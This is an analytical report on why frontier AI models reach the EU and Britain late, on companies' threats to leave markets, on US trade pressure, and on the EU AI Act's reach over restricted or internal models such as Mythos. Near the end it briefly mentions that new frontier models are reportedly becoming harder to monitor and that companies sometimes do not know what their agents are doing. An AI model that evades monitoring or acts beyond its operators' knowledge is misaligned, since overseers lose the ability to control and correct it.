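Meta had the highest rate of the four companies, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain. The other three must therefore average less than 11% in the EU, so judging European access by Meta's behaviour would greatly overstate the problem for the industry as a whole.

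GovAI counts 68 cases of delay or non-release, which is about 18% of 375. It seems to count the EU and Britain separately, so that a model missing from both appears twice, because 11% of 375 (about 41) and 7% of 375 (about 26) add up to almost exactly 68.

A simple count also gives an obscure model the same weight as the best one in the world. GovAI deals with this by checking access to whichever model ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Britain never had to wait for the top model. The EU got the web app version of Claude 3 Opus 71 days after Anthropic launched it in the United States on 4 March 2024. The delay affected Anthropic's whole app, which had not yet opened in the EU. European software companies could use the model through Anthropic's API on the same day as American ones.

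Google had a similar delay a year earlier with Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. Americans and Britons could try Bard from March 2023. Google planned to open it in the EU in June, but the Irish Data Protection Commission said it had not received enough information about how Bard would handle personal data. Google postponed the EU launch until July and kept Bard running elsewhere.

Bard's launch came closer to pre-approval than anything involving Llama or Siri. The Irish regulator had no power to license chatbots, but Google held Bard back from the EU's roughly 450 million people until it had answered the regulator's questions. It kept offering Bard in the United States and Britain, which is consistent with the previous section's cost comparison for a company facing a short review in one large market.

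GovAI's findings on causes are more tentative. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of the 68 cases, and they attribute 56 mainly to regulation. Nine seem to have had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The researchers assign no main cause to the other three. The study has had extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

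Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially for training on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video ran into more trouble than text-only models, which fits what happened with Llama. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed releases. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models only came into force in August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study's data ends. The researchers caution that enforcement could still create new barriers (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*).

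The EU and Britain have broadly the same data protection law, so the gap between 11% and 7% needs another explanation. GovAI attributes it to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to language models, which is close to Arnal's argument and to what Meta said in 2024. The four-point gap does not necessarily capture the whole effect of regulation, because British data protection law may also have caused some of the British delays, and the gap excludes those.

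### Can the companies' explanations be trusted?

A company may blame regulation for a delay because it wants the rule changed and angry customers could help, or because its product is unfinished and it would rather not admit it.

According to smartmania.cz's *Na Siri AI si uživatelé v Evropě počkají nekonečně dlouho*, Mark Gurman, a journalist known for accurate reporting on Apple, accuses the company of using the absence of Siri AI to put pressure on the Commission. He says Apple hopes that frustrated customers will turn against the EU's approach. He doubts that Siri AI is good enough to cause much of an uproar, although he says he regularly gets complaints from European readers.

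mobiFlip suspects the second. It calls Apple's explanation a pretext, because Siri AI was probably unfinished in June and Apple could have offered Europeans a version without some of the extras. There is some support for this. Siri AI was still a test version in the autumn, and it did not work in German even after Apple added five languages.

Comparing Siri AI on the Mac and the iPhone is one way to check such claims, because the product is the same but the law is different. People in Germany can use Siri AI in English on a Mac but not on an iPhone. Missing languages and unfinished software would affect both devices, whereas the DMA's interoperability duty applies only to Apple's iPhone software. So the DMA almost certainly explains why Apple treats the two differently. Even without the DMA, though, Apple might not have given most Europeans a good Siri AI in September.

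The evidence on Apple Intelligence is weaker. The features worked early on European Macs too, which again suggests that the DMA mattered. But they came to European iPhones in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish, and the DMA's text had not changed in the meantime. Apple had probably become less worried about the law, and had probably also seen no point in launching in Europe before it could offer European languages.

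Meta planned a multimodal launch in Britain, where the GDPR's wording is nearly the same, so the wording alone did not make a launch impossible. This supports Meta's complaint, which was about slow and unpredictable regulators. The complaint is less convincing because OpenAI and Google offered multimodal models in the EU in 2024 under the same regulators, and Meta itself said that both were already training on European data. The law evidently did not prevent such a launch, although Meta may have had more to fear than they did, since it owned the social networks that the posts came from and had already received very large GDPR fines.

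It is also hard to see why a dispute about training should stop Meta from releasing a model, since it could have trained one without Europeans' posts. According to Axios, Meta said it needed European data so that its products would reflect the region's terminology and culture. This is a fair reason to expect a worse product in Europe, but not much of a reason to refuse Europeans a licence, and Meta was willing to offer them text-only models during the same dispute. Meta may have feared that regulators would look harder at models that can process people's faces and voices. It may also have wanted to show Brussels what Europe would lose under strict enforcement. Nobody outside Meta can say how much each motive mattered.

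This uncertainty affects GovAI's figures because public sources on why a model came late will often repeat what the company said. Some of the 56 cases attributed to regulation may therefore be ones in which regulation was an excuse. Regulation would still be the main cause of at least half the delays unless GovAI had misjudged at least 23 of the 56. A single company with a grievance could wrongly blame regulation that often, but this is less likely across four competitors, since each loses customers by staying away.

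### Late or never?

GovAI found that 89% of model releases reached the EU, and 93% reached Britain, without a delay relative to the United States. The remaining 11% in the EU is still large enough for a government to take seriously, particularly if its businesses wanted those models. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, quotes GovAI researcher John Lidiard, who wants policymakers to consider such delays when they design and implement AI rules.

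Models held back from Europe probably arrive late more often than they never arrive. GovAI's percentages combine the two outcomes, so this is a judgement from a handful of well-known cases. Bard took under four months to reach the EU, Claude's app arrived 71 days after Claude 3 Opus launched, and Apple Intelligence took about five months. The clearest long-term absence is Meta's multimodal Llama, which European developers could not license in 2024 or when the next generation came out in 2025. It is not yet clear whether Siri AI will arrive.

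The distinction between delaying a product and never releasing it also matters less for AI models than for most products, because a long enough delay has much the same effect as never getting the model. If a company releases a better model every few months, a European who gets each one five months late is often using a model that Americans have already replaced.

Delays in Europe became less common over time, and GovAI found none among models released to the public in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that the companies had become more commercial, with experienced legal departments and stronger reasons to sell everywhere, and that regulators had clarified how data protection law applied. If that clarity helped, a government considering pre-approval should worry about vague rules as well as strict ones. Meta did not know what the regulators would demand or when they would decide.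 An approval rule with published criteria and a fixed deadline could be much stricter than the GDPR and still be easier to plan around, though no company has yet had to respond to one for a frontier model.

GovAI's count leaves out models that developers offered only to selected organisations, such as Anthropic's Mythos. GovAI notes that American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which had been widely available. It concludes that American national security policy may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

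## When a company threatens to leave a market, who gives way?

Technology companies threaten to leave markets more often than they leave. In the best-known disputes, the company usually stayed, or came back after both sides made concessions. The exception is Meta's refusal to carry news in Canada, which has lasted more than three years. These disputes were about privacy, a draft of the AI Act and payments to newspapers, so they are only indirect evidence of how a developer would respond to a rule requiring approval before release.

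### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI could hardly run ChatGPT without processing what people typed into it, so it closed the service to users in Italy.

The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement published on 12 April, lists what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, ask Italian users to declare that they were over 18, and let people correct or erase false statements about themselves and object to the use of their data in training. It also had to stop claiming that its contract with users entitled it to train on their data, and rely on their consent or its legitimate interests instead. It had until September to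 introduce a proper system for checking ages.

ChatGPT returned in Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after it closed there. OpenAI said it had "addressed or clarified" the issues, according to Fortune (2023). ANSA (2023) reported that OpenAI also gave some of the new information to users outside Europe, a very small example of the Brussels Effect.

OpenAI gave way on most points, but none of the demands required it to retrain the model or make it less useful. The regulator also compromised by letting ChatGPT return without making OpenAI prove that the original training had been lawful. It left that question to a longer investigation.

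The investigation achieved less than the order. In November 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without a proper legal basis and for failing to run a public information campaign the regulator had ordered. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land (2026) explains that under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office takes the lead on that company. OpenAI had no such office when Italy acted in 2023, so any national authority could act against it. By the time of the fine, Ireland's authority had taken the lead. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final GDPR enforcement decision against generative AI, so its annulment leaves none in force.

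Italy's quick order stopping OpenAI's service produced results within a month, but its fine took 20 months to arrive and produced none. Italy would find it harder to repeat the order today because OpenAI now answers mainly to the Irish regulator, though the GDPR still allows other authorities to take urgent temporary measures.

### OpenAI's two-day threat

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act and would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Altman was mainly worried about the draft's "high risk" category, which might have covered ChatGPT and GPT-4 and brought extra safety requirements.

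Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules were not negotiable. Two days after his original remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). In The Decoder's view (2023), Altman had only been stating the obvious, and OpenAI would never have left a market of more than 500 million customers to Google.

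OpenAI still got much of what it wanted. The final Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and does not class them as high-risk merely because people can use them for almost anything. But this is weak evidence that the threat worked. Altman told Reuters that same week he had already heard the draft would be "pulled back". Negotiations then continued until December, and France, Germany and Italy pushed for lighter rules on such models, partly to help Europe's own AI companies.

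### Paying for news in Australia and Canada

In early 2021 the Australian parliament was about to pass the News Media Bargaining Code, which would let the government make a platform bargain with news publishers. If the talks failed, an arbitrator would choose one side's offer. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, but stayed and signed deals with publishers. On 18 February, during the pandemic, Facebook blocked news as well as the pages of health departments, emergency services and charities.

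Within a week, Facebook agreed to restore news after the government offered amendments. The main one required the minister to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the code to it. Facebook then signed its own deals, and the government never applied the code to any platform.

Both sides could claim to have won. The code led to deals worth A$200 million to A$250 million a year, according to Bucy (2026), but Facebook and Google had made them voluntarily and could let them lapse. In 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would not renew its deals, while Google renewed many, according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy* (2026). The government could do little because a platform could avoid the code by removing news, a weakness that the Prime Minister of Australia's *Consultation on the News Bargaining Incentive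 now open* (2026) acknowledges.

In August 2026, Australia passed a law that charges large platforms 2.5% of their Australian digital advertising revenue whether or not they carry news, according to *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026). Blocking news would therefore no longer save Meta any money. The law only covers groups with more than A$250 million a year in local digital advertising revenue, and they can reduce or avoid the charge by making agreements with at least eight news businesses, according to ChannelNews. It is too early to say whether Meta will make deals, pay or find another way to resist.

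Canada passed the Online News Act, a law similar to Australia's original code, in June 2023. Meta began blocking news in Canada that August. Google negotiated, and the government exempted it from bargaining with individual publishers in return for C$100 million a year. This was far less than the roughly C$172 million that officials had earlier estimated Google would owe. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, Google paid C$102 million in January 2026 for the second year and is the only platform the Act regulates.

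The Canadian government has wavered over the Act. In August 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney hinted that he might replace or rescind it, according to iPhone in Canada's *Facebook News Ban May End* (2025). By January 2026 the government had "no intention" of changing it, according to *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections* (Osman and Patriquin, 2026). Yet the government and Meta reportedly came close to a deal later that year. In exchange for its own exemption, Meta would have stopped blocking news, sought commercial deals with publishers and funded two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money. Global News' *Talks with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal, Miller says* attributes these details to *Politico* and an unnamed official.

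That proposal was part of wider trade talks between Canada and the United States, which collapsed in August. In November the culture minister, Marc Miller, conceded that the Act and a related law on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would", according to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026). Meta was still blocking news in Canada later that month.

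| Dispute | What the state wanted | What the company did | How long it lasted | Who moved | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy and OpenAI, 2023 | Privacy information, age checks, ways to object | Closed ChatGPT in Italy, then made changes | About four weeks | Mostly OpenAI | ChatGPT is available; a court has annulled the later fine |
| EU and OpenAI, 2023 | Compliance with the draft AI Act | Spoke of leaving | Two days | OpenAI withdrew the threat; the EU later changed the draft | OpenAI operates in the EU |
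| Australia and Facebook, 2021 | Payments to publishers | Blocked news, then signed deals | About a week | Both | Meta let its deals lapse; a new levy applies even without news |
| Canada and Google, 2023 | Payments to publishers | Agreed to pay a fixed sum | About five months after the Act passed | Both | Google pays about C$100 million a year |
| Canada and Meta, 2023 onwards | Payments to publishers | Blocked news | Over three years | Neither, so far | News is still blocked |

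### Why did the outcomes differ?

OpenAI could comply cheaply in Italy because it mostly needed new web pages, forms and an age question. But cost alone does not explain what Meta did in Canada, where officials estimated in 2023 that Facebook would owe about C$62 million a year, a trivial sum for a company of Meta's size. Meta objected to the principle of paying for links to news, and it had reason to worry that other governments would copy a law that worked, just as Canada had borrowed the idea from Australia.

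The risk that other countries will copy a rule can also make a company more willing to comply. Italy was enforcing a law that already applied throughout the EU, and because OpenAI had no European office, it could have faced separate orders from other national authorities. Satisfying the Italian regulator helped OpenAI prepare for the others. Pre-approval might encourage compliance in the same way, since a developer could reuse much of its safety case in a second country, but the developer might also resist the first country fiercely to avoid accepting that governments may veto its launches.

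The companies also stood to lose very different amounts by refusing. OpenAI lost every user in Italy. Google's search engine would have been worse without news. Meta only had to remove news from Facebook and Instagram, and it kept its Canadian users and the advertising revenue they brought in. In Australia, it justified dropping its news deals by arguing that people don't come to Facebook for news.

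A developer facing pre-approval would be closer to Meta's position than to OpenAI's, because it could withhold the new model while continuing to sell the old one. If customers were content with the old one, it could hold out for a long time. Australia's solution of charging platforms whether or not they carry news would not work well here. A government that charged a developer for failing to launch a model would be penalising it for keeping an unapproved model off the market, which the approval rule requires.

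Leaving an entire market is much more expensive. In the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025), Zach Meyers reports that Europe supplied 22% of Meta's revenue and 24% of Apple's. He adds that digital companies can serve extra users at almost no cost, so leaving Europe would not free up resources they could profitably use elsewhere, though this is less true of an AI developer that is short of chips. Until recently, Meyers notes, companies that threatened to leave or withhold services often backed down.

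Public anger was most useful to a government when it came quickly and people blamed the company. Facebook blocked health and emergency pages in Australia, which gave it a strong reason to settle. In Canada, politicians attacked Meta for blocking news during the wildfires of 2023, but Meta did not relent, and most people went on using Facebook. Some of the pressure has since shifted to the government. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian policy magazine, published an article calling for the Act's repeal and arguing that short videos and influencers' commentary had replaced reported news on Meta's platforms. Meyers gives a similar example from the EU, where the late arrival of Threads, Meta's rival to X, caused little fuss.

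Five famous disputes, three of them about news, are too few to separate these influences properly. The outcomes seem to fit best with how much the company would lose by refusing. OpenAI complied in Italy and withdrew its threat to leave the EU, Google paid, and Meta held out where it had little to lose.

### Pressure from Washington

Another reason for Meta to wait in Canada is that the US government may get the Online News Act changed for it. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, named the act as a concern in December 2025, ahead of a review of North America's trade agreement (Karadeglija, 2026). Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, said in November 2026 that trade talks would "very likely" resolve the matter. In *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, Heer (2026) suspects that her statement was itself a pressure tactic.

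The wider campaign began on 21 February 2025, when President Trump signed a memorandum promising to defend American companies from "overseas extortion". He told the Trade Representative to consider reopening investigations into digital services taxes in Britain, France, Italy and three other countries. These taxes fall on the local revenue of large online companies, most of which are American. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered discriminatory.

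Canada gave way first. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks when Canada was about to collect its digital services tax, and Canada rescinded the tax two days later. But it kept the news law, and in August 2026 it ended trade talks, accusing the White House of demanding last-minute changes that threatened Canadian sovereignty.

The EU responded to the threats of August 2025 by asserting its sovereign right to regulate business on its own territory. In a joint trade statement that month, it had agreed to work with Washington on "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). The Commission still fined Google €890 million under the Digital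 Markets Act the following month. Trump then ordered a trade investigation and said he was considering a tariff (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*).

Britain kept its 2% digital services tax when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. That December, the United States suspended a separate agreement on technology cooperation, and press reports linked the decision to complaints about British digital rules and food standards.

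Australia also went ahead with its news levy, despite Meta's claim that it breached the US-Australia trade agreement and could draw an American response (Constantin, 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*). Parliament passed the levy at a rate of 2.5%, up from the proposed 2.25%. The White House accused Australia of extortion (Kukolja, 2026, *Big tech companies will have to pay to publish Australian news content*), and the US Trade Representative was already reviewing other Australian digital rules.

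US tariff threats now take longer to carry out. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, so the administration now relies mainly on Section 301, a trade law that requires an investigation first. The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) describes a large set of tariffs proposed under that law in November, including up to 15% on EU goods. These tariffs are a response to excess manufacturing capacity, not retaliation over digital rules.

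American pressure has therefore had mixed results, even against Canada, which sells most of its exports to the United States. Any non-host state considering pre-approval would still have to take that pressure into account. A government might be willing to go without a new model for three months but unwilling to risk tariffs on its carmakers. A safety rule that raised no money and applied equally to American, Chinese and European models would be harder to portray as extortion than a tax, though Washington might still object. Meyers similarly advises the EU to avoid even the appearance of singling out American companies.

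### Did withholding soften EU law?

EU digital law has become more lenient since Meta and Apple began holding products back in 2024. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to clarify that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The Commission presents both changes as part of a drive to simplify regulation.

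There is a fairly good argument that withholding products contributed to the proposed changes to the GDPR. Meta had complained about the rules on training with European data when it refused to license its multimodal models in Europe. In September 2024 it organised an open letter, signed by Ericsson, Spotify and other European companies, which warned that Europe could miss out on multimodal and open models and asked for clear rules on training with European data. Withholding a product can lead local companies to lobby on a foreign company's behalf. Fourteen months after the letter, the Commission proposed much of what it had asked for.

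But the Commission could have made the same proposal without Meta's boycott. Data protection authorities had disagreed about AI training for years. The Irish regulator asked its European counterparts for a joint opinion while dealing with Meta's plan to train on Europeans' posts. That plan would have raised the same legal question even if Meta had licensed its models to everyone.

The changes in EU law also do not closely match the products that companies held back. Apple has twice withheld AI features because of the Digital Markets Act, yet the Commission rejected its proposals for Siri AI and later fined Google under the same law. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any language models, but the EU postponed part of it anyway. The postponement did not cover the Act's main rules for general-purpose models, which frontier developers care about most.

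There are several other explanations for the EU's change of direction. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, published an influential report in September 2024 that blamed regulation for part of Europe's economic weakness. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply with the AI Act were late. The simplification drive also covers laws unrelated to AI, such as those on companies' environmental reporting. *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect*, a short commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, attributes the change to lobbying by industry and member states and to a belief that Europe must win an AI race. Another explanation is pressure from Washington, which grew over the same period, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the companies.

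Meyers puts most of the blame on European lawmakers. He argues that the EU still has most of its market power, since it takes about 30% of the world's imports of services. He sees poor lawmaking as the greater danger, because the EU has passed more than 100 digital laws in recent years, often in a hurry and without working out how they overlap. National governments then add requirements of their own. If EU rules make a product worse or more confusing, companies will confine the changes to Europe or keep the product out, and other governments will stop copying the rules.

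Meyers's essay dates from January 2025, before the Commission proposed its changes to the GDPR and the AI Act, so it cannot explain why the EU made them. But it gives a reason to doubt that withholding products was the main cause. Badly designed rules could have led companies to hold products back and also led the EU to revise its laws, even if the withholding had no effect on the revision. Withholding probably gave critics of the GDPR a vivid example and may have led the Commission to propose the changes sooner. There is no good evidence that the EU would have left its laws alone if Meta and Apple had launched everything on time.

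## What can the EU do about a model that is not sold there?

Meta and Apple withheld products that many Europeans wanted. In April 2026, the EU had a different problem with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wasn't offering the model to the general public anywhere, and European officials mainly wanted to find out how dangerous it was. They could not get access to it, even though the EU had a detailed law on such models. Britain published test results for the model within about a week without having such a law.

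### Who tested Mythos, and when

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to chosen partners because it thought the model was good enough at finding security flaws to make large cyberattacks more likely. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the partners were 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name.

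Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview by agreement with Anthropic. The institute found that the model was a significant advance on earlier ones but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems.

*Politico* asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contacts with Anthropic. Only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was discussing Mythos with the company, and it had not been able to test the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to comment. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, was in touch with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that helps developers comply with the AI Act. The Commission did not say whether those talks covered Mythos.

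The Decoder attributes the gap mainly to expertise. The British institute had £100 million in public money and more than 100 technical staff, and had already tested at least 16 models. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but rigid pay scales and slow hiring had made it hard to recruit specialists. This explanation is plausible, since Anthropic had no legal duty to give the British institute access either.

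In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, its model for security work. By then, the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, its spokesman Thomas Regnier avoided the question.

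Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access in late May, after pressure from the EU, according to Exame's *Anthropic libera acesso ao Mythos para agência europeia* (2026). The two sides then spent months negotiating the type of access. American export controls interrupted the talks in June, and foreign institutions had to wait several more weeks for Mythos after Washington relaxed the controls. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version. Anthropic had released it to selected partners three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

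ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, by then the latest version. Exame, citing an unnamed source, reports that the British institute did not have it either, so Britain's early access to one version did not guarantee access to the next. Anthropic declined to comment on ENISA's access. Neither side appears to have said publicly whether ENISA can test the model with its safeguards off, or whether it can share the results with the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act. A European official told AFP that such a delay could happen again, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026).

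### What counts as placing a model on the market?

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply mainly to companies that place a model on the EU market.

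Under Article 3(9) of the AI Act, a company places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there in the course of business, whether or not it charges. The law firm Freshfields lists examples from the Commission's guidelines, including offering the model through an API, a chatbot, a mobile app or a public download site.

A model can be on the EU market without a public launch. If Anthropic had given a single French bank commercial access to Mythos Preview through an API, that would seem to be enough. Whether the model was on the EU market in April may therefore depend on who the 40 unnamed organisations were, and on whether companies such as Microsoft used it in their European offices. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the Act, told *Politico* that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. The Commission said only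 that it was examining the legal implications.

*Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to explicitly exclude use in the EU in their contracts. A developer that did this could give a model to dozens of companies outside the EU without taking on the Act's duties for it, as long as those companies kept to the contract.

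Limited release is also a precaution that European guidance recommends for dangerous models. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* suggests that Anthropic was following this guidance when it restricted Mythos to vetted partners. This is awkward for the EU, because a developer cautious enough to keep a model out of Europe may have no EU duties for it.

A clear answer would not have helped the Commission much in April anyway, because it could not enforce these duties until 2 August.

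### Does the Act cover models that stay inside the company?

The July break-in at Hugging Face made this question more urgent, because OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš 2026, Lawfare) argues that the Act may still cover such models and that companies cannot assume otherwise. Andrš considers this especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build new versions of themselves, because much of that work happens inside the company.

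The best support for this view is in the Commission's guidelines and Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. Together they exempt a model used only internally if it isn't essential for providing a product or service and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that fails either condition can count as placed on the market even if no customer uses it directly.

Suppose the company that makes Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, sells an older model in Europe and keeps Heron in its laboratory in California. The exemption probably applies if Heron only runs experiments there. But if Heron checks every answer the older model gives to European customers, the company is using it to provide a service in the EU, so EU rules probably cover Heron.

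The Commission may also be able to rely on its definition of a model's lifecycle. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission counts everything from the large pre-training run onwards as part of the lifecycle, and the duties apply throughout. If Heron were a further-trained version of the older model, the Commission could argue that both belong to the same lifecycle. That argument would be weaker if the company had trained Heron from scratch and never sold it.

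*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways the Act could cover internal use, all based on Article 2(1)(a) to (c). Point (a) covers companies that place models on the EU market or put AI systems into service there, wherever they are based. Point (b) covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, which might include the company's Dublin office if its engineers used Heron. Point (c) covers foreign companies when people use their systems' output in the EU. But (b) and (c) concern AI systems, meaning products built around models. Even if these points bring the company within the Act, they do not clearly impose the safety duties for general-purpose models.

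The opposing reading relies mainly on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, concludes that OpenAI's research model fell outside these definitions, but accepts there is substantial room for interpretation.

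Four members of the European Parliament also think the Act leaves out research and testing, and they want to close the gap. One of them is Brando Benifei, who helped write the law. Regnier disagrees. He told AFP that, from the testing phase onwards, the Act can apply to any developer that loses control of a model if this affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack.

Regnier's reading could help the Commission respond to an incident but would be less useful for preventing one. If the Act covered a test only once the model had escaped and caused damage in Europe, a developer would not know beforehand whether it had to meet the Act's safety requirements. Incident reporting has a similar problem. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that developers may not have to report future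 incidents.

There seems to be a fairly strong case that the AI Act covers a model that supports services sold in the EU. For a model used only in research, the argument for exclusion under Article 2(8) looks stronger than the argument for coverage, partly because the exclusion is in the Act itself, while the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

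### What has the Commission done since August?

The Commission can now require a developer to hand over documents and information under Article 91. If what it receives is inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also demand corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled.

Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, up to 3% of that turnover. A developer can also be fined for ignoring an information request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation. The 7% maximum mentioned in an earlier section applies to practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring.

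*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. This power is weaker than a pre-approval requirement, and the description leaves unclear which unreleased models the Act covers.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, less than four weeks after its powers began. One set covered safety, including how developers used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on the market. The other covered copyright and training data.

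The Commission said it had sent safety or copyright questions to more than 30 companies in total, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen later said that about ten companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions. Her figures fit that total better than the claim in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

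In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These facilities should make the Commission less dependent on developers' test results, though it would still need access to the models.

The companies answered the August questions, but on 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked complete information and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She added that the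 companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public, according to Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice* (31 July). This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what a less cooperative developer would do.

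The Commission does not appear to have opened a formal investigation, fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers. Virkkunen told reporters in November that information requests always come first and that investigations were possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In an open letter that month, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use all of these powers, including fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to get better at checking developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rely on what developers say about themselves.

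### Which powers work on a company that stays away?

The EU can do more about a model that is not sold there if the company does other business in the EU than if it does none. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell other models in Europe, so the Commission can put pressure on them even when their newest model is not on sale there.

| Power | If the developer sells an older model in the EU | If the developer sells nothing in the EU |
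| --- | --- | --- |
| Request information | Binding for the older model; less certain for Heron | The developer can probably ignore the request |
| Evaluate a model | Possible for the older model, and for Heron only if the Act covers it | Little chance without the developer's consent |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | A real threat to the older model if it breaks the rules, but none to Heron | Nothing to withdraw |
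| Fine the developer | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover for a breach | No clear basis for a fine, and little to collect it from |

Information requests are probably the most useful of these powers against a developer that withholds only its newest model. The Commission can ask how the developer tests and secures the models it sells in Europe, and may learn something about Heron from the answers, since developers often use the same staff and methods for different models. But Article 91 only covers information needed to show that the developer is meeting its duties under the Act. If the Act does not cover Heron, the developer could refuse to answer questions that are only about Heron.

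The Commission could not lawfully take the older model off the market just because the developer refused to hand over Heron. It would need to find a breach involving the older model or show that the Act covered Heron. A developer with a lot of European revenue might still cooperate to stay on good terms with its regulator. This motive may have influenced Anthropic, which gave ENISA access 12 days after the first information requests. But Anthropic had made its offer in May, before the Commission had any of these powers, so the requests are unlikely to be the main reason.

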